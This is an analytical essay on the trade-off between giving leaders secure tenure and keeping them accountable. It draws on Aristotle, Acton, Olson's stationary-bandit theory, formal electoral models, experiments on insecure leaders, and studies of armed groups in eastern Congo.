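# The Tension Between Securing Power and Keeping It Accountable

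## What it means for power to be secure, contestable and accountable

People who hold power over others differ in how securely they hold it. A hereditary monarch may expect to rule until death, while a militia commander can lose everything to a rival overnight. Political theorists and economists study how such expectations change the way people use their power. Their work suggests making leaders secure, because those who fear losing their position often behave worse, but this is hard to reconcile with the need to keep leaders insecure enough that they don't escape correction. The same choice arises for AI-empowered actors, meaning people, companies or governments whose power rests largely on control of advanced AI.

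The argument for security depends on the time horizon, or how far ahead a power-holder expects to benefit from the position. A governor who expects to be gone by spring gains nothing from the autumn harvest, so he has little reason to leave the farmers their seed. In the economist Mancur Olson's version, a roving bandit takes everything, while a stationary one does better by leaving his victims something to live on. Insecure rulers also act out of fear. In Book V of the *Politics*, Aristotle listed the traditional methods tyrants use to keep power: they get rid of anyone who stands out, pay informers, set friends against each other, and keep the people too poor and busy to conspire. Aristotle thought a tyrant distrusts even his friends, because he knows that everyone wants to overthrow him and that his friends are best placed to do it. On this view, much of what bad rulers do is self-defence,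 and they would do less of it if they had less to fear.

The best-known statement of the opposite view comes from a private letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887). The historian Lord Acton criticized Mandell Creighton, a clergyman who had written a history of the papacy, for his leniency towards the popes who built the medieval Inquisition. Creighton, as Acton read him, wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton wanted them to presume the opposite, and more strongly as the power grew. People remember his sentence "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", but the one before it is more relevant here. In it, Acton says the historian's verdict has to make up for "the want of legal responsibility". The popes had set up a tribunal and written its procedure, and no court could call them to answer for it. Acton objected to the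 lack of such a court, not to the length of their reigns.

In his reply, Creighton agreed that men in power usually act below the moral level of the people they rule. But he thought that they depend on forces behind them, and that there is generally a point below which they cannot sink with impunity. That limit exists only where power is contestable, meaning that others have a real chance of taking it away, either through an available procedure or through rivalry.

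Stated this strongly, the claims seem to contradict each other. If fear of removal causes abuse, every election and every rival should lead to some abuse, but if impunity causes it, so should every guarantee of tenure. Aristotle offered an early solution in the same book, arguing that kingship lasts longer when its powers are narrower, because a limited king behaves less like a despot and his subjects envy him less. In Sparta, his main example, two men shared the kingship, and King Theopompus restricted it further by creating the ephors, a board of magistrates. According to the story, when his wife asked whether he was ashamed to leave his sons less power than he had inherited, he answered that the power he left them would last longer.

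This is thin evidence. Aristotle offered only two durable monarchies, Sparta and the Molossians of north-western Greece, and the causation could run the other way, since a dynasty that already feels safe may be more willing to give up powers. But a Spartan arrangement shows how power could be both secure and accountable. According to Xenophon's *Constitution of the Lacedaimonians*, in the Scaife ATLAS text, the king swore every month to reign by the established laws, and the ephors swore on the city's behalf to keep his kingship "unshaken" as long as he kept his oath.

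### Four things that "security" runs together

The Spartan bargain was possible because a person's security in office has several parts, and a constitution can set them separately.

*Arbitrary removal risk* is the chance of losing a position however well one behaves. A coup by an ambitious rival creates this risk, and so does a new government that dismisses all of its predecessor's appointees. *Conduct-linked removal* is losing a position because of one's conduct. The *cost of losing office* is what happens to a leader afterwards, which can range from comfortable retirement to prison or death. The core of *accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

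That last definition follows the one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court or auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because no one in particular has to examine it. A tyrant who followed Aristotle's advice on staying in power would be transparent but unaccountable by Bovens's definition, because he would give a public account of his revenue and spending but keep enough power to rule whether his subjects liked it or not.

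An official whom nobody can dismiss may still be accountable, because the consequences can take other forms. Bovens counted fines, vetoes and the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. He also mentioned Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who had to answer allegations of nepotism and corruption in a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice. Officials can also be removed without being held accountable, as in a coup, because the officers who carry it out seldom ask them for an explanation first.

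What the forum judges also matters. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that an actor may have to give information about procedures, performance or outcomes. *Procedural accountability* means being judged on how a decision was made, and *outcome accountability* means being judged on its results. When luck strongly affects the results, a forum that looks only at outcomes will sometimes dismiss officials who did everything right. To officials, this risk of removal is close to arbitrary, even though the forum believes it is punishing conduct.

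*Entrenchment* here means protection from removal that holds even after misconduct. A leader can be protected against a coup or a partisan purge without being entrenched.

### When the threat of removal works

The political scientist John Ferejohn gave these ideas a mathematical form in *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), and economists and political scientists still build on his model. In it, an officeholder privately sees how favourable conditions are and then chooses how hard to work. Voters see only the product of conditions and effort, so they cannot tell idleness from bad luck. They can only set a standard and vote out any incumbent who misses it. The incumbent slacks if the standard is too low, but gives up on re-election and takes whatever the office offers now if it is too high.

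Voters in this model don't believe challengers' promises, but without a challenger they could not threaten to replace the incumbent. Voters get more out of incumbents when office is valuable and incumbents are patient, and less when a defeated incumbent has a good chance of returning to office. To control the incumbent, voters also need a shared measure of overall performance. Ferejohn showed that if each voter looks only at his or her own share of the benefits, the incumbent can play them off against each other until none of them gets anything.

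A simpler model in the same tradition separates the two kinds of removal. Suppose office is worth $w$ per period, and an abuse brings a one-off gain $G$. Let $h$ be the arbitrary removal risk in each period, and let $d$ be the chance that abuse leads to removal for an official who would otherwise have stayed. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the official gives today to a reward one period away. For someone who behaves, holding office is worth this period's $w$ plus the discounted chance of still being there in the next, so that $V = w + \delta(1-h)V$, or

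$$V = \frac{w}{1-\delta(1-h)}$$

Abuse adds $G$ immediately. With probability $d$ it also destroys the future that the official would otherwise have kept, which is worth $\delta(1-h)V$. The official therefore behaves when

$$\delta(1-h)\,d\,V \ge G$$

Take $w = 1$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $G = 2$, and compare three officials.

| Arbitrary removal risk $h$ | Chance that abuse leads to removal $d$ | Value of office to someone who behaves $V$ | Expected loss from abuse $\delta(1-h)dV$ | Result when $G = 2$ |
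|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 2.9 | Behaves |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Abuses |
| 0.05 | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | Abuses |

The threat of removal deters only officials who can expect to keep their office by behaving well. The official with $h = 0.5$ faces the same chance of punishment as the one who behaves, but has little to protect because they will probably lose the job soon anyway. The official with $d = 0$ has a lot to protect, but nobody can remove them.

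More oversight is not enough to deter abuse in the insecure case. With $h = 0.5$, even certain removal after abuse ($d = 1$) gives an expected loss of only 0.8, compared with a gain of 2. Paying the official more could work, but office would have to be worth almost five times as much. With $h = 0.05$, a watchdog that catches and removes abusers only about a third of the time is enough. These thresholds depend on the numbers chosen, but in general a lower risk of arbitrary removal makes a given amount of oversight more effective, and it does not deter abuse when there is no oversight at all.

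Later work on Ferejohn's model showed that security can also serve as a reward. Ferejohn had concluded that voters should hold incumbents to the same standard in every term, but Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment on his paper, traced that conclusion to a mathematical error. A demanding standard in later terms makes office less worth keeping, so incumbents make less effort in earlier ones. Voters therefore do better to start strict and become more lenient. In Gieczewski and Li's example, an incumbent's chance of losing office is 50% in the first term, 38% in the second and 34% in the third, and it settles near 32%.

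Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard*, took this further, with voters who can remember an incumbent's whole record. Where incentives are hard to provide, the best rule for voters can be to promise complete job security after enough successes. The politician does no work from then on, but voters are still better off overall because the prospect of security drew so much effort beforehand. So a secure incumbent is not proof that accountability has failed. But the result requires voters to honour a promise that they would later prefer to break, and when Acharya and colleagues let voters renegotiate, no politician ever became fully entrenched. The model also assumes that the worst an entrenched politician can do is nothing. Voters stand to lose much more if they give this security to a ruler who can do active harm.

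### What the simple model leaves out

The simple model treats all officials as alike, so removal can only deter. When officials differ, removal can also replace bad ones with good ones. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) studied voters who face a mixture of good politicians, who always make an effort, and opportunists, who make one only when it pays. If conditions are too poor to keep opportunists working all the time, every opportunist eventually shirks and is removed, so voters end up with a good politician whom they keep permanently. Acton also attributed bad conduct partly to character, since he thought that great men were almost always bad men even before authority could corrupt them.

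Kartik and colleagues found that discipline can break down even where conditions favour it. Voters may come to expect that incumbents with a good reputation will start to make less effort, and so replace them. Opportunists then have less reason to earn a good reputation, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling. Voters' own habits can therefore create the arbitrary removal risk described above.

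Sorting also takes time, and it needs a replacement procedure that works throughout. Sorting doesn't help if one early abuse produces *lock-in*, where nobody inside the system can still change the distribution of power or the ruling values.

The model also holds the gain from abuse fixed, but security may raise it. Campante, Chor and Do (2008), in *Instability and the Incentives for Corruption*, pointed out that a firm will pay more to bribe an official who is likely to stay in office long enough to deliver. In their account, officials with a weak hold on office embezzle because their time is short, while those with a very firm hold attract bribes. Comparing countries, they found that corruption was highest where incumbents were either very unstable or very stable, as this account implies. The pattern held when they used several different measures, but it relies on indices of perceived corruption.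 Their main measure of stability, average time in office, also cannot distinguish leaders who are safe only from coups from leaders who are safe from any kind of removal.

A larger omission is that the official in the simple model takes $h$ and $d$ as given, whereas real leaders spend money and effort on changing them. Campante and colleagues allowed for this by letting the incumbent divert resources into staying in power, which in their account includes spending on schools and hospitals as well as police and patronage. Leaders who protect themselves by building schools may do no harm, but attempts to lower $d$ are more worrying, and the worked example shows how tempting they could be. Suppose that the chance to abuse comes up every period. Permanently eliminating conduct-linked removal would be worth about 13.8 to the official with $h = 0.05$, twice the value of holding the office honestly,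 and about 1.6 to the official with $h = 0.5$. Protecting someone from arbitrary removal therefore makes the threat of dismissal more effective but also increases the gain from disabling it. An arrangement like Sparta's thus depends on the king having no power over the ephors.

The model also omits the harm of losing office, since a removed official receives nothing, good or bad. A harsher fate after removal would strengthen deterrence if officials could not protect themselves. But a leader who can fight back and expects prison or death may decide that the safest course is to make removal impossible.

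## Experiments on leaders who can lose their position

Leaders may also protect themselves when they risk losing much less than their freedom. Psychologists have studied this by giving people authority over others, making that authority insecure for some of them, and comparing how they use it. In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) ran five experiments on when leaders serve their group and when they serve themselves. Leaders mostly served the group, but some whose position was unstable withheld valuable information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, and prevented a proficient member from influencing the group's task.

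A leader who cared only about the task would have done the opposite. This behaviour makes sense if the leader sees a capable subordinate as a possible replacement and cares more about staying in charge than about the group's success.

Only leaders high in dominance motivation responded to instability in this way, and even they stopped when their group was competing against a rival. Maner and Case (2016), in *Dominance and Prestige*, describe dominance as a way of gaining rank through coercion, intimidation and the selfish manipulation of group resources. They contrast it with prestige, which people gain when others freely defer to their knowledge or skill. People who pursue dominance tend to be calculating and to see others as allies who help their rise or foes who hinder it.

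So Maner and Mead's result is about people who want to dominate, who may be a minority of those in experiments. It could still matter a good deal in the outside world, because leaders are not a random sample. Maner and Case cite evidence that people high in testosterone, which researchers have linked to aggression and competitiveness, are more likely to rise to high rank. If people who want to dominate are also more likely to seek and win power, the leaders who react worst to insecurity will be more common in high office than in experiments.

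*On keeping your enemies close* reports three more experiments by the same two researchers, which found the same pattern in a different behaviour. Leaders high in dominance motivation sought physical or social closeness to a group member who threatened their power, apparently to control the threat. Again, they did this only when their power was unstable and no rival group was present. To an outsider, it might have looked like close cooperation. These results make the pattern more credible, but replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

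### Insecure leaders and the people around them

Insecurity can also make leaders suspicious of people who have done nothing to threaten them. In *Leader power, power stability, and interpersonal trust*, Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues (2019) found in three experiments and a field study that people in unstable positions of power trusted others less because they worried more about losing their power. Trust here means willingness to depend on what others do without being able to monitor or control it.

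Rice Business' *When Power Feels Precarious, Trust Falls Apart*, a summary of this research, describes an experiment with 206 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers asked them to imagine being a vice-president of sales with either high or low power. Some read that the firm would move them to another division as part of a productivity initiative. Participants who saw their position as unstable distrusted their co-workers more, whether or not the researchers had given them a reason for the move.

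The co-workers in this scenario had not caused the reassignment, so suspicion of them did nothing to prevent it. Money did not fully explain the distrust, which rose even when losing power brought an economic benefit. In the field study, too, among managers with relatively high power, those who thought their jobs were unstable expressed more distrust of their subordinates.

Leaders' distrust of their subordinates can change who takes part in decisions, though it is not misconduct, and a manager has some reason for it when a deputy really is after the job. In three studies reported in *Antecedents of leaders' power sharing*, Feenstra, Jordan and colleagues (2020) found that leaders in unstable positions shared less power with their subordinates. A fourth study identified distrust as a reason. A fifth separated doubts about subordinates' goodwill from doubts about their ability, and found that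 instability reduced power sharing through both kinds of distrust, with a stronger effect towards relatively senior subordinates.

Excluding senior colleagues could matter more for accountability than hoarding information does. Colleagues with a real share in decisions are often the people best placed to notice that a leader is doing something wrong and to stop it. If the threat of removal makes a leader insecure enough to exclude them, it may weaken a check that already exists.

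### Competition inside the group and outside it

Maner and Mead found that competition with a rival group stopped leaders from acting selfishly. Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019), in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, found that competition made matters worse. They took their title from a 1991 message by the Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi, who argued that fear corrupts the powerful, rather than power itself. (As Wisse and colleagues note, her critics later accused her of acting out of the same fear.)

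Their first field study covered 159 pairs of Dutch employees and their direct supervisors. Supervisors rated how much they feared that subordinates would undermine them, resist their instructions or try to take their position, and how much their organization encouraged employees to compete with each other. Subordinates separately rated how often their supervisor did self-serving things, such as taking credit for a subordinate's work. Subordinates reported more self-serving behavior from more fearful supervisors, and the relationship was more than twice as steep in highly competitive workplaces as in less competitive ones.

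The second field study covered 233 employees in 56 Dutch teams, and this time the employees rated how competitive their workplace was. In highly competitive teams, a supervisor whose fear was one standard deviation higher was rated 0.30 points more self-serving on a five-point scale, a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations in those ratings. In less competitive teams, the difference was only 0.07 points and was not statistically significant.

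Most of these supervisors behaved well, with average scores for self-serving behaviour of 1.30 in the first study and 1.54 in the second, where 1 meant "never". The causation could also run the other way, because a supervisor who takes credit for other people's work has good reason to expect them to rebel. Graduate students recruited the participants partly through their own workplaces and personal networks, so the samples may not represent Dutch workplaces.

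To test causation, Wisse and colleagues ran an experiment with 387 supervisors in the United States. Each imagined being the marketing director of a large company, with a team of 17. The researchers varied whether the company encouraged internal competition and whether the director's position seemed safe, then asked how likely the supervisors would be to act in self-serving ways. The table gives the average scores, with higher scores meaning stronger self-serving intentions.

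| Company climate | Position safe | Position at risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not competitive | 2.40 | 2.62 | 0.22 (not statistically significant) |
| Competitive | 2.28 | 2.88 | 0.60 |

The combination of competition and insecurity produced the highest scores. Competition did not make secure leaders more selfish. Those in the competitive company had the lowest scores, although that difference is small. Across both climates, putting the leader's position at risk raised the average score by 0.41 points, or about 0.45 of a standard deviation.

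The participants received a dollar to answer questions about an imagined job, so their answers are weak evidence of what the same supervisors would do at work. Supervisors in the insecure version also read that their employees were neglecting their assigned projects and sabotaging them to get the supervisor's position, while those in the secure version read about enthusiastic and loyal employees. Some of the difference may therefore be retaliation against a bad team. Mooijman and colleagues' reassignment scenario avoids this problem because the team did not cause the threat, but the outcome was distrust rather than selfish behaviour.

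Wisse and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the role of competition, but their data cannot distinguish between them. One is that people lose more when they lose a position in a workplace where the winners take everything. The other is that people who believe their colleagues are trying to gain at their expense try to do the same to them.

Neither explanation contradicts Maner and Mead's result, because the two teams studied different kinds of competition. A talented subordinate may take the leader's job in a competitive workplace, but can help the leader win when the whole group faces a rival. A leader who sidelines skilled people then suffers from the group's defeat, and shared danger may also make the leader identify more with the group.

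The selfish actions that disappeared in Maner and Mead's experiments were all directed at the leader's own group. The experiments therefore don't show that outside rivals make leaders behave well in general. Rivalry could make leaders treat their colleagues better while encouraging recklessness towards everyone else, which would be a serious concern if the rivals were AI projects.

### Asking leaders for reasons

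Other experiments looked at whether leaders had to answer for their actions, rather than at threats to their position. In *Leader power and self-serving behavior*, Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2012) found across three studies that powerful leaders acted less selfishly when they were accountable. Accountability made less difference to leaders with little power, which suggests that it is most useful for leaders with the most power to abuse.

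Researchers often measure selfishness by how leaders divide a limited resource. *The Dark Side of Leadership*, a 2009 doctoral thesis by Rus, examined power and accountability in two studies. In one, Rus measured how many of 420 points leaders kept for themselves. In the other, leaders rated their own self-serving actions. Rus points out that such decisions are often ambiguous, because many people think a leader deserves a larger share. Taking more points is therefore mild misconduct at most, and accountability may work partly by making leaders consider what share they could defend to others.

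The kind of accountability leaders face also affects how self-serving they are. In *Masters of the universe*, Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied people who invested other people's money under moral hazard, a situation in which the person taking a risk does not bear its full cost. Across three studies, power made people more self-serving only when they lacked procedural accountability, which means having to justify how they made their decisions. Procedural accountability also reduced self-serving choices.

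Judging the procedure might work better than judging the outcome. Suppose an investor keeps a tenth of any profit and bears none of the losses. A bet with equal chances of gaining 100 and losing 150 earns the investor 5 on average and costs the clients 30. If the bet pays off, a supervisor who looks only at results sees a successful investor. If it fails, the supervisor cannot tell it from a sensible investment that had bad luck. But an investor who has to explain the decision must defend a bet that loses the clients money on average, whether or not it paid off.

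These findings are compatible with the research on insecure leaders. A company board could ask its chief executive for reasons more often while making it clear that the executive will not lose the job because of a rival's manoeuvring. But a body that can demand reasons can often dismiss the leader too, so having to explain a decision to it may make the leader more careful, more frightened, or both.

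Two experiments by Dou (2022), in *Analysis of the Reverse Impact upon Power Effect Due to the Instability*, come close to testing this combination, because they made power unstable by tying it to performance. In one, participants divided money in pairs made up of a more powerful "distributor" and a weaker "recipient". Roles were fixed in the first round. Before the second, Dou told everyone that a distributor who performed badly would swap places with the recipient in the third. Distributors took more for themselves than recipients did while roles were fixed, but took less than recipients did once they could lose their role.

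In Dou's other experiment, on gambling, powerful participants took more risks than powerless ones when their roles were stable and fewer when their roles were unstable. The evidence on risk is mixed, though. Wisse and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky in which people with unstable power took more risks. In Dou's money experiment, the stable round always came first, so practice or a change of mood between rounds could account for part of the result.

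Still, Dou's findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that insecurity always makes leaders more selfish. The participants who most wanted power showed the greatest restraint when they could lose it, whereas in Maner and Mead's experiments the leaders with the strongest desire for dominance did the damage. The two traits are not identical, but these results could both arise because people who badly want to keep power do whatever seems likely to keep it. Dou's distributors could keep their role by performing well. Some leaders can also keep theirs by making a potential replacement look worse or by keeping that person away from the task.

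If this is right, the effect of a threat depends on what the leader can do about it. Judging leaders against a standard encourages them to meet it, but judging them against their subordinates also gives them a reason to hold those subordinates back. Dou's experiments cannot establish this, because they introduced the insecurity and the performance standard at the same time. A better test would use four groups, varying both whether leaders are secure in their position and whether they must explain their decisions. It would show whether leaders who fear a rival still hoard information when they have to explain themselves.

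Participants in experiments hold power only briefly, which limits what the experiments can show about deterrence. In the simple model, deterrence depends on a valuable future in office. Dou's distributors had only one more round ahead of them, and Wisse and colleagues' marketing directors existed only on a screen. Such studies can detect a reaction to insecurity, but not the restraint that might come from expecting another ten years in office. They also leave out the most dangerous reactions, because no participant could hire guards or rewrite the rules for their own removal.

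Wisse and colleagues suggest making leaders feel safer through fair procedures for demotions, reorganizations and layoffs. Those who remove leaders would then be asked to justify their decisions too. But explaining the decision may not be enough. Mooijman and colleagues' participants distrusted their co-workers even when they knew the reason for their reassignment, perhaps because they still had no way to prevent it. For a procedure to be fair, leaders would probably need to know in advance what conduct could lead to their removal, and have a chance to answer the charge before anyone decides.

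## Rebels in eastern Congo before and after they lost control of villages

Unlike participants in experiments, armed groups that govern territory have weapons and years of future income to protect. Economists often analyse such groups with the theory of the stationary bandit, which Olson (1993) set out in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. Under anarchy, roving bandits steal whatever they find, so people produce little and there is little to steal. If one bandit becomes strong enough to hold an area and keep the others out, he will receive part of whatever it produces from then on, which gives him what Olson called an encompassing interest. McGuire and Olson (1998) argued in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that such a bandit gains by limiting his theft, making the limit known, and providing order and other public goods.

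Suppose a village produces crops worth $80(1-t)$ a year when the bandit takes a share $t$ of them, because people work less when they keep less. Taking either a quarter or three quarters brings him 15 a year, while taking half brings him 20, the most he can get. He could instead seize the seed, tools and livestock, which are worth 60, and leave nothing to tax. Let $h$ again be the risk of arbitrary removal, now per year, and keep the discount factor of 0.9. Taxing is then worth $20/(1-0.9(1-h))$ to him. He could also open a market, which would cost him 20 now and add 5 a year to his takings from next year.

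| Yearly risk of losing the village $h$ | Value of taxing | Value of seizing everything | Value of the extra tax from a market costing 20 | What the bandit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 138 | 60 | 29 | Taxes and opens the market |
| 0.2 | 71 | 60 | 13 | Taxes but builds nothing |
| 0.5 | 36 | 60 | 4 | Seizes everything |

He switches from taxing to seizing when the risk passes about 26% a year. Olson argued more generally that an autocrat who expects to rule only briefly will confiscate any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time.

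Even the most secure bandit in the table takes half the crop. A ruling group that also earns its living in the village would take less, because it too would lose income when the tax shrinks the harvest. With these numbers, a group that earns a quarter of the village's income would set a tax of one third, and a group that earns half would set none. The theory therefore favours a democratic majority over even a secure autocrat.

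*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the bandit as nearly a profit-maximizer, and that Stalin and Mao did not behave like one. A ruler who wants to remake society may ruin his own tax base even if he expects to rule for a long time. Olson's theory therefore applies best to rulers who mainly want what their subjects produce, as many armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo do.

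In *Bandits or States?*, Sanchez de la Sierra and Marchais studied 136 villages in eastern Congo and found that armed groups settled where there was something to tax. When world demand for coltan, a mineral used in electronics, jumped in 2000, groups took control of coltan sites and set up taxes that lasted for years after demand collapsed. A later rise in the price of gold had no such effect, probably because miners can easily hide gold from tax collectors. Sanchez de la Sierra and Marchais also found that control by a single armed group increased local economic activity.

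This shows that bandits settle where taxing is profitable, but not that expecting to stay for a long time restrains them. A richer village also attracts rivals, so whoever holds it can expect to lose it sooner. A better test would use an event that shortens the time bandits expect to stay without changing the village's wealth.

### The FDLR and operation Kimia II

Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues found such an event for *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025). They studied the FDLR (Forces Démocratiques de Libération du Rwanda), a group that former Rwandan soldiers and militia members formed after the 1994 genocide. Although the FDLR was among the most brutal groups in the region, it governed most of Basile, a remote district of about 3,100 square kilometres in South Kivu province, from 2005 to 2009.

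FDLR fighters collected poll taxes in 94% of the villages they held there, tolls in 83% and market taxes in 28%. The average household paid them about $65 a year, perhaps 7% to 11% of its income. They also ran courts, and in one area the village chiefs had asked the FDLR's leaders for protection. In a given year, armed groups of any kind attacked 6% of these villages, about half the rate elsewhere. But in the same period, FDLR fighters were pillaging villages they did not control.

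Villagers did not necessarily feel safe either. In *On the Ends of the State* (2021), an earlier version of the study, Henn and colleagues reported that people considered their security effective in 22% of the FDLR's villages, compared with 38% of the other villages.

In March 2009, about 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops began an operation called Kimia II to drive out the FDLR. The FDLR had at most 4,000 fighters, and by December it had left the targeted villages in Basile without a fight. But the army was too weak to secure what it had taken. It left a fifth of the villages unoccupied, and in others the soldiers often lived in distant barracks. The fighters moved into the nearby Itombwe forest, within reach of the people they had been taxing.

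The Congolese government launched Kimia II as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in a different province. This matters for the test because the government was not reacting to growing violence in Basile, and the FDLR could not have kept its villages by treating them better. From the fighters' point of view, the risk of being removed by the operation was almost entirely arbitrary.

Researchers interviewed 1,537 households in 239 villages and reconstructed each village's history of attacks since 1995. Henn and colleagues compared the change in villages the FDLR had controlled in 2008 with the change in other villages over the same years. They left out one district where the army had withdrawn in 2011 and let other FDLR factions in. Before 2009, attacks in the two sets of villages followed similar trends. Afterwards, the yearly chance of an FDLR attack rose by 24 percentage points more in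 the villages the FDLR had lost than in the others, from a starting level of 7%.

The raids brought other violence, partly because the fighters abducted villagers to carry the loot. In the paper's detailed results, the share of villages that experienced kidnapping in a year rose from 6% to 30%, plunder from 8% to 26%, and rape from 4% to 14%. The paper's introduction lists the increases as 24 percentage points for kidnapping, 10 for plunder and 18 for rape, but it seems to have swapped the last two figures.

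Villagers lost less money than before, however. The yearly tax on an average village fell from $17,902 to $10,620, and state officers now collected it informally. Raiders stole more from an average household, about $4 of goods a year instead of $0.50, but the household saved $27 in tax. The FDLR therefore took less from these villages after losing them, but it did so far more violently, and each raid left the households it hit permanently poorer.

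Henn and colleagues returned in 2022 to collect data on later years and found the attacks had stayed above their earlier level for four to five years. Former fighters said that the army had established real control of Basile by 2015, which made even pillaging impossible, and that the factions had left for other provinces.

### Theft, revenge or better reporting

Villagers might have become more willing to report attacks once the fighters no longer lived among them. Henn and colleagues checked this against a public database of conflict events, which showed the same increase. They also calculated that attacks would have risen even if villagers had invented up to 24% of those they reported in the former FDLR villages after Kimia II.

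For the most convincing check, Henn and colleagues interviewed 22 FDLR members who had been in Basile, and these men described 51 attacks. Sixteen of the pillages they described were in villages from the sample, and 12 of those matched an attack that villagers had dated to within two years of the date the men gave. In 11 of the 12, both sides said the purpose was to pillage.

That also counts against revenge as the motive, as do the villagers' accounts of individual attacks. Pillaging raids account for about 22 points of the 24-point increase, while attacks meant as punishment rose by only 4 points and attempts at reconquest did not rise. These figures overlap because an attack could have more than one motive. The choice of victims also fits theft. Fighters seeking revenge would have singled out state officials, members of other armed groups and relatives of the chief, but these households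 were no more likely to be attacked than their neighbours. Richer households were at greater risk, and the FDLR kept spies in the villages to find out who owned what. The raiders also tended to strike where the army was absent. The FDLR's leaders did order attacks on civilians to put pressure on the government, but those attacks were short-lived and hit villages in North Kivu, far from Basile.

Hunger is another possible explanation for the attacks. The fighters had lost most of their income, and a poor armed group may steal more whatever its time horizon. Henn and colleagues reasoned that hungry fighters would raid any village they could reach, but they found that attacks rose only in villages where the FDLR could rarely collect anything. This supports Olson's explanation, though need could well have added to the effect, since the same operation took away both the fighters' income and their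 future in the villages.

An average pillage brought in goods worth $5,465, while taxing a village brought in about $1,490 a month. A group that expected to keep taxing for more than 3.7 months would therefore earn more by taxing than by pillaging. One former member of an armed group said, "Those who prefer to pillage, it is because they know they cannot stay."

The main weakness is the small sample, with only 18 villages in Basile. To check whether the result could be due to chance, Henn and colleagues randomly assigned FDLR control to villages 10,000 times, and almost never got an effect as large as the one they found. The evidence still comes from a single operation against a single group.

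State pressure sometimes leads armed groups to govern more rather than become more predatory. Lessing, Blattman and colleagues studied gangs in Medellín, Colombia, where the authorities redrew internal borders in 1987, which placed some blocks closer to state security forces than others. Over the next three decades, gangs closer to the state governed their neighbourhoods more, especially where there was more drug money to protect. Their leaders said they ruled to shield that money from the police, who make fewer seizures and arrests in orderly, loyal neighbourhoods. Unlike the FDLR, the gangs could reduce the threat they faced by governing. The experiments on insecure leaders suggested the same pattern.

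### Buying rebels out at Sun City

The Congolese government had earlier tried negotiation. In the Sun City peace agreement of the early 2000s, it brought a rebel coalition called the RCD (Rassemblement Congolais pour la Démocratie) and local militias known as Mai-Mai into the national army. Among the villages these groups had controlled, Henn and colleagues found that the state's share rose from less than 10% to 40% within three years, while the rebels' share fell from 90% to less than 10%. The share of these villages that experienced violence fell from 30% to less than 10%, whereas violence rose after Kimia II. Henn and colleagues also compared these villages with others and found no increase in violence that the agreement could have caused.

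In Olson's terms, the agreement gave fighters a new income to replace the one they were losing. They lost less by giving up power, and those with army posts had less need to raid their old villages. But the agreement also showed others what they could gain from an armed group. Eastern Congo had few armed groups before the agreement and many more in the years after, and some openly asked for the same treatment. One demanded posts in the national government and the provincial administration for people from its home area.

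Some rebels who joined the army kept their own chains of command. Laurent Nkunda, who came from the RCD, built a parallel force of around 10,000 troops in North Kivu. Mutinies became much more common, and officers who left sometimes took their weapons or armed new groups. The army also lost legitimacy because RCD officers took many senior commands in the east. Rwanda had backed the RCD, so some Congolese came to see the army as a tool of Rwanda.

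The evidence for these later harms is weaker than the evidence that the agreement did not cause violence. It consists mostly of timing and other researchers' interviews. There is no comparison group, because people throughout the region could see what the rebels had received. Other causes may have contributed to the new rebellions.

Sun City and Kimia II also differ too much to be a fair test of whether paying rebels works better than fighting them. They involved different groups in different periods, and Sun City came at the end of a large war, when violence was high and could fall further. The RCD and the Mai-Mai had agreed to a deal, whereas the FDLR was a foreign group that the government could hardly have invited into its army. Henn and colleagues found that, across Africa since the 1990s, rebel violence against civilians rose moderately after governments retook territory by force but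 did not rise after peace agreements. This comparison has a similar problem, because governments probably sign agreements mostly with rebels who are already willing to stop.

Henn and colleagues conclude that force makes more sense when the state can protect villages afterwards, and that bargaining makes more sense when it can commit to keeping its promises and to not negotiating with the next group. A weak state can do neither very well. They also accept that leaving a rebel group in place may be better for villagers if no one is challenging its control. Olson's theory implies the same, but the villagers would have no way to remove a ruler who later became worse, and the peace would last only while the group felt safe.

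### Why more turnover can make compromise easier

The Congo also had the opposite problem under Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled it for more than three decades. By Olson's reasoning, a ruler that secure should have looked after the country's economy. *Political Economy and the Structure of Taxation* (2006), an early draft of work on this question by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Mikhail Golosov and Aleh Tsyvinski, lists his rule among the longest-lived regimes with disastrous results. A few such cases prove little, but their model shows why a firm hold on power can make things worse.

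*Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2011) describes an economy with several groups, one of which holds power at any time. All of them work, and then the group in power decides who gets what. It can't make binding promises. The groups would do best with a compromise in which each receives a steady share whoever rules, but the group in power is tempted to seize everything. If it does, the others stop working because they expect to lose whatever they produce. From then on, the rulers have only their own output, and those out of power have nothing.

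Suppose that each of two groups does work each year that produces 2 and takes effort worth 1, so that each gains 1 a year under the compromise. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth 10 today. A ruling group that seizes everything gains 3 in the first year, its usual 1 plus the other group's 2. If it is certain to stay in power, it then gains 1 in every later year, which is worth 9 today. Breaking the compromise is therefore worth 12, so the group breaks it. But if a coin toss decides who rules each year, the group can expect only half of that 9. Breaking the compromise is then worth 7.5, and the group is better off keeping it.

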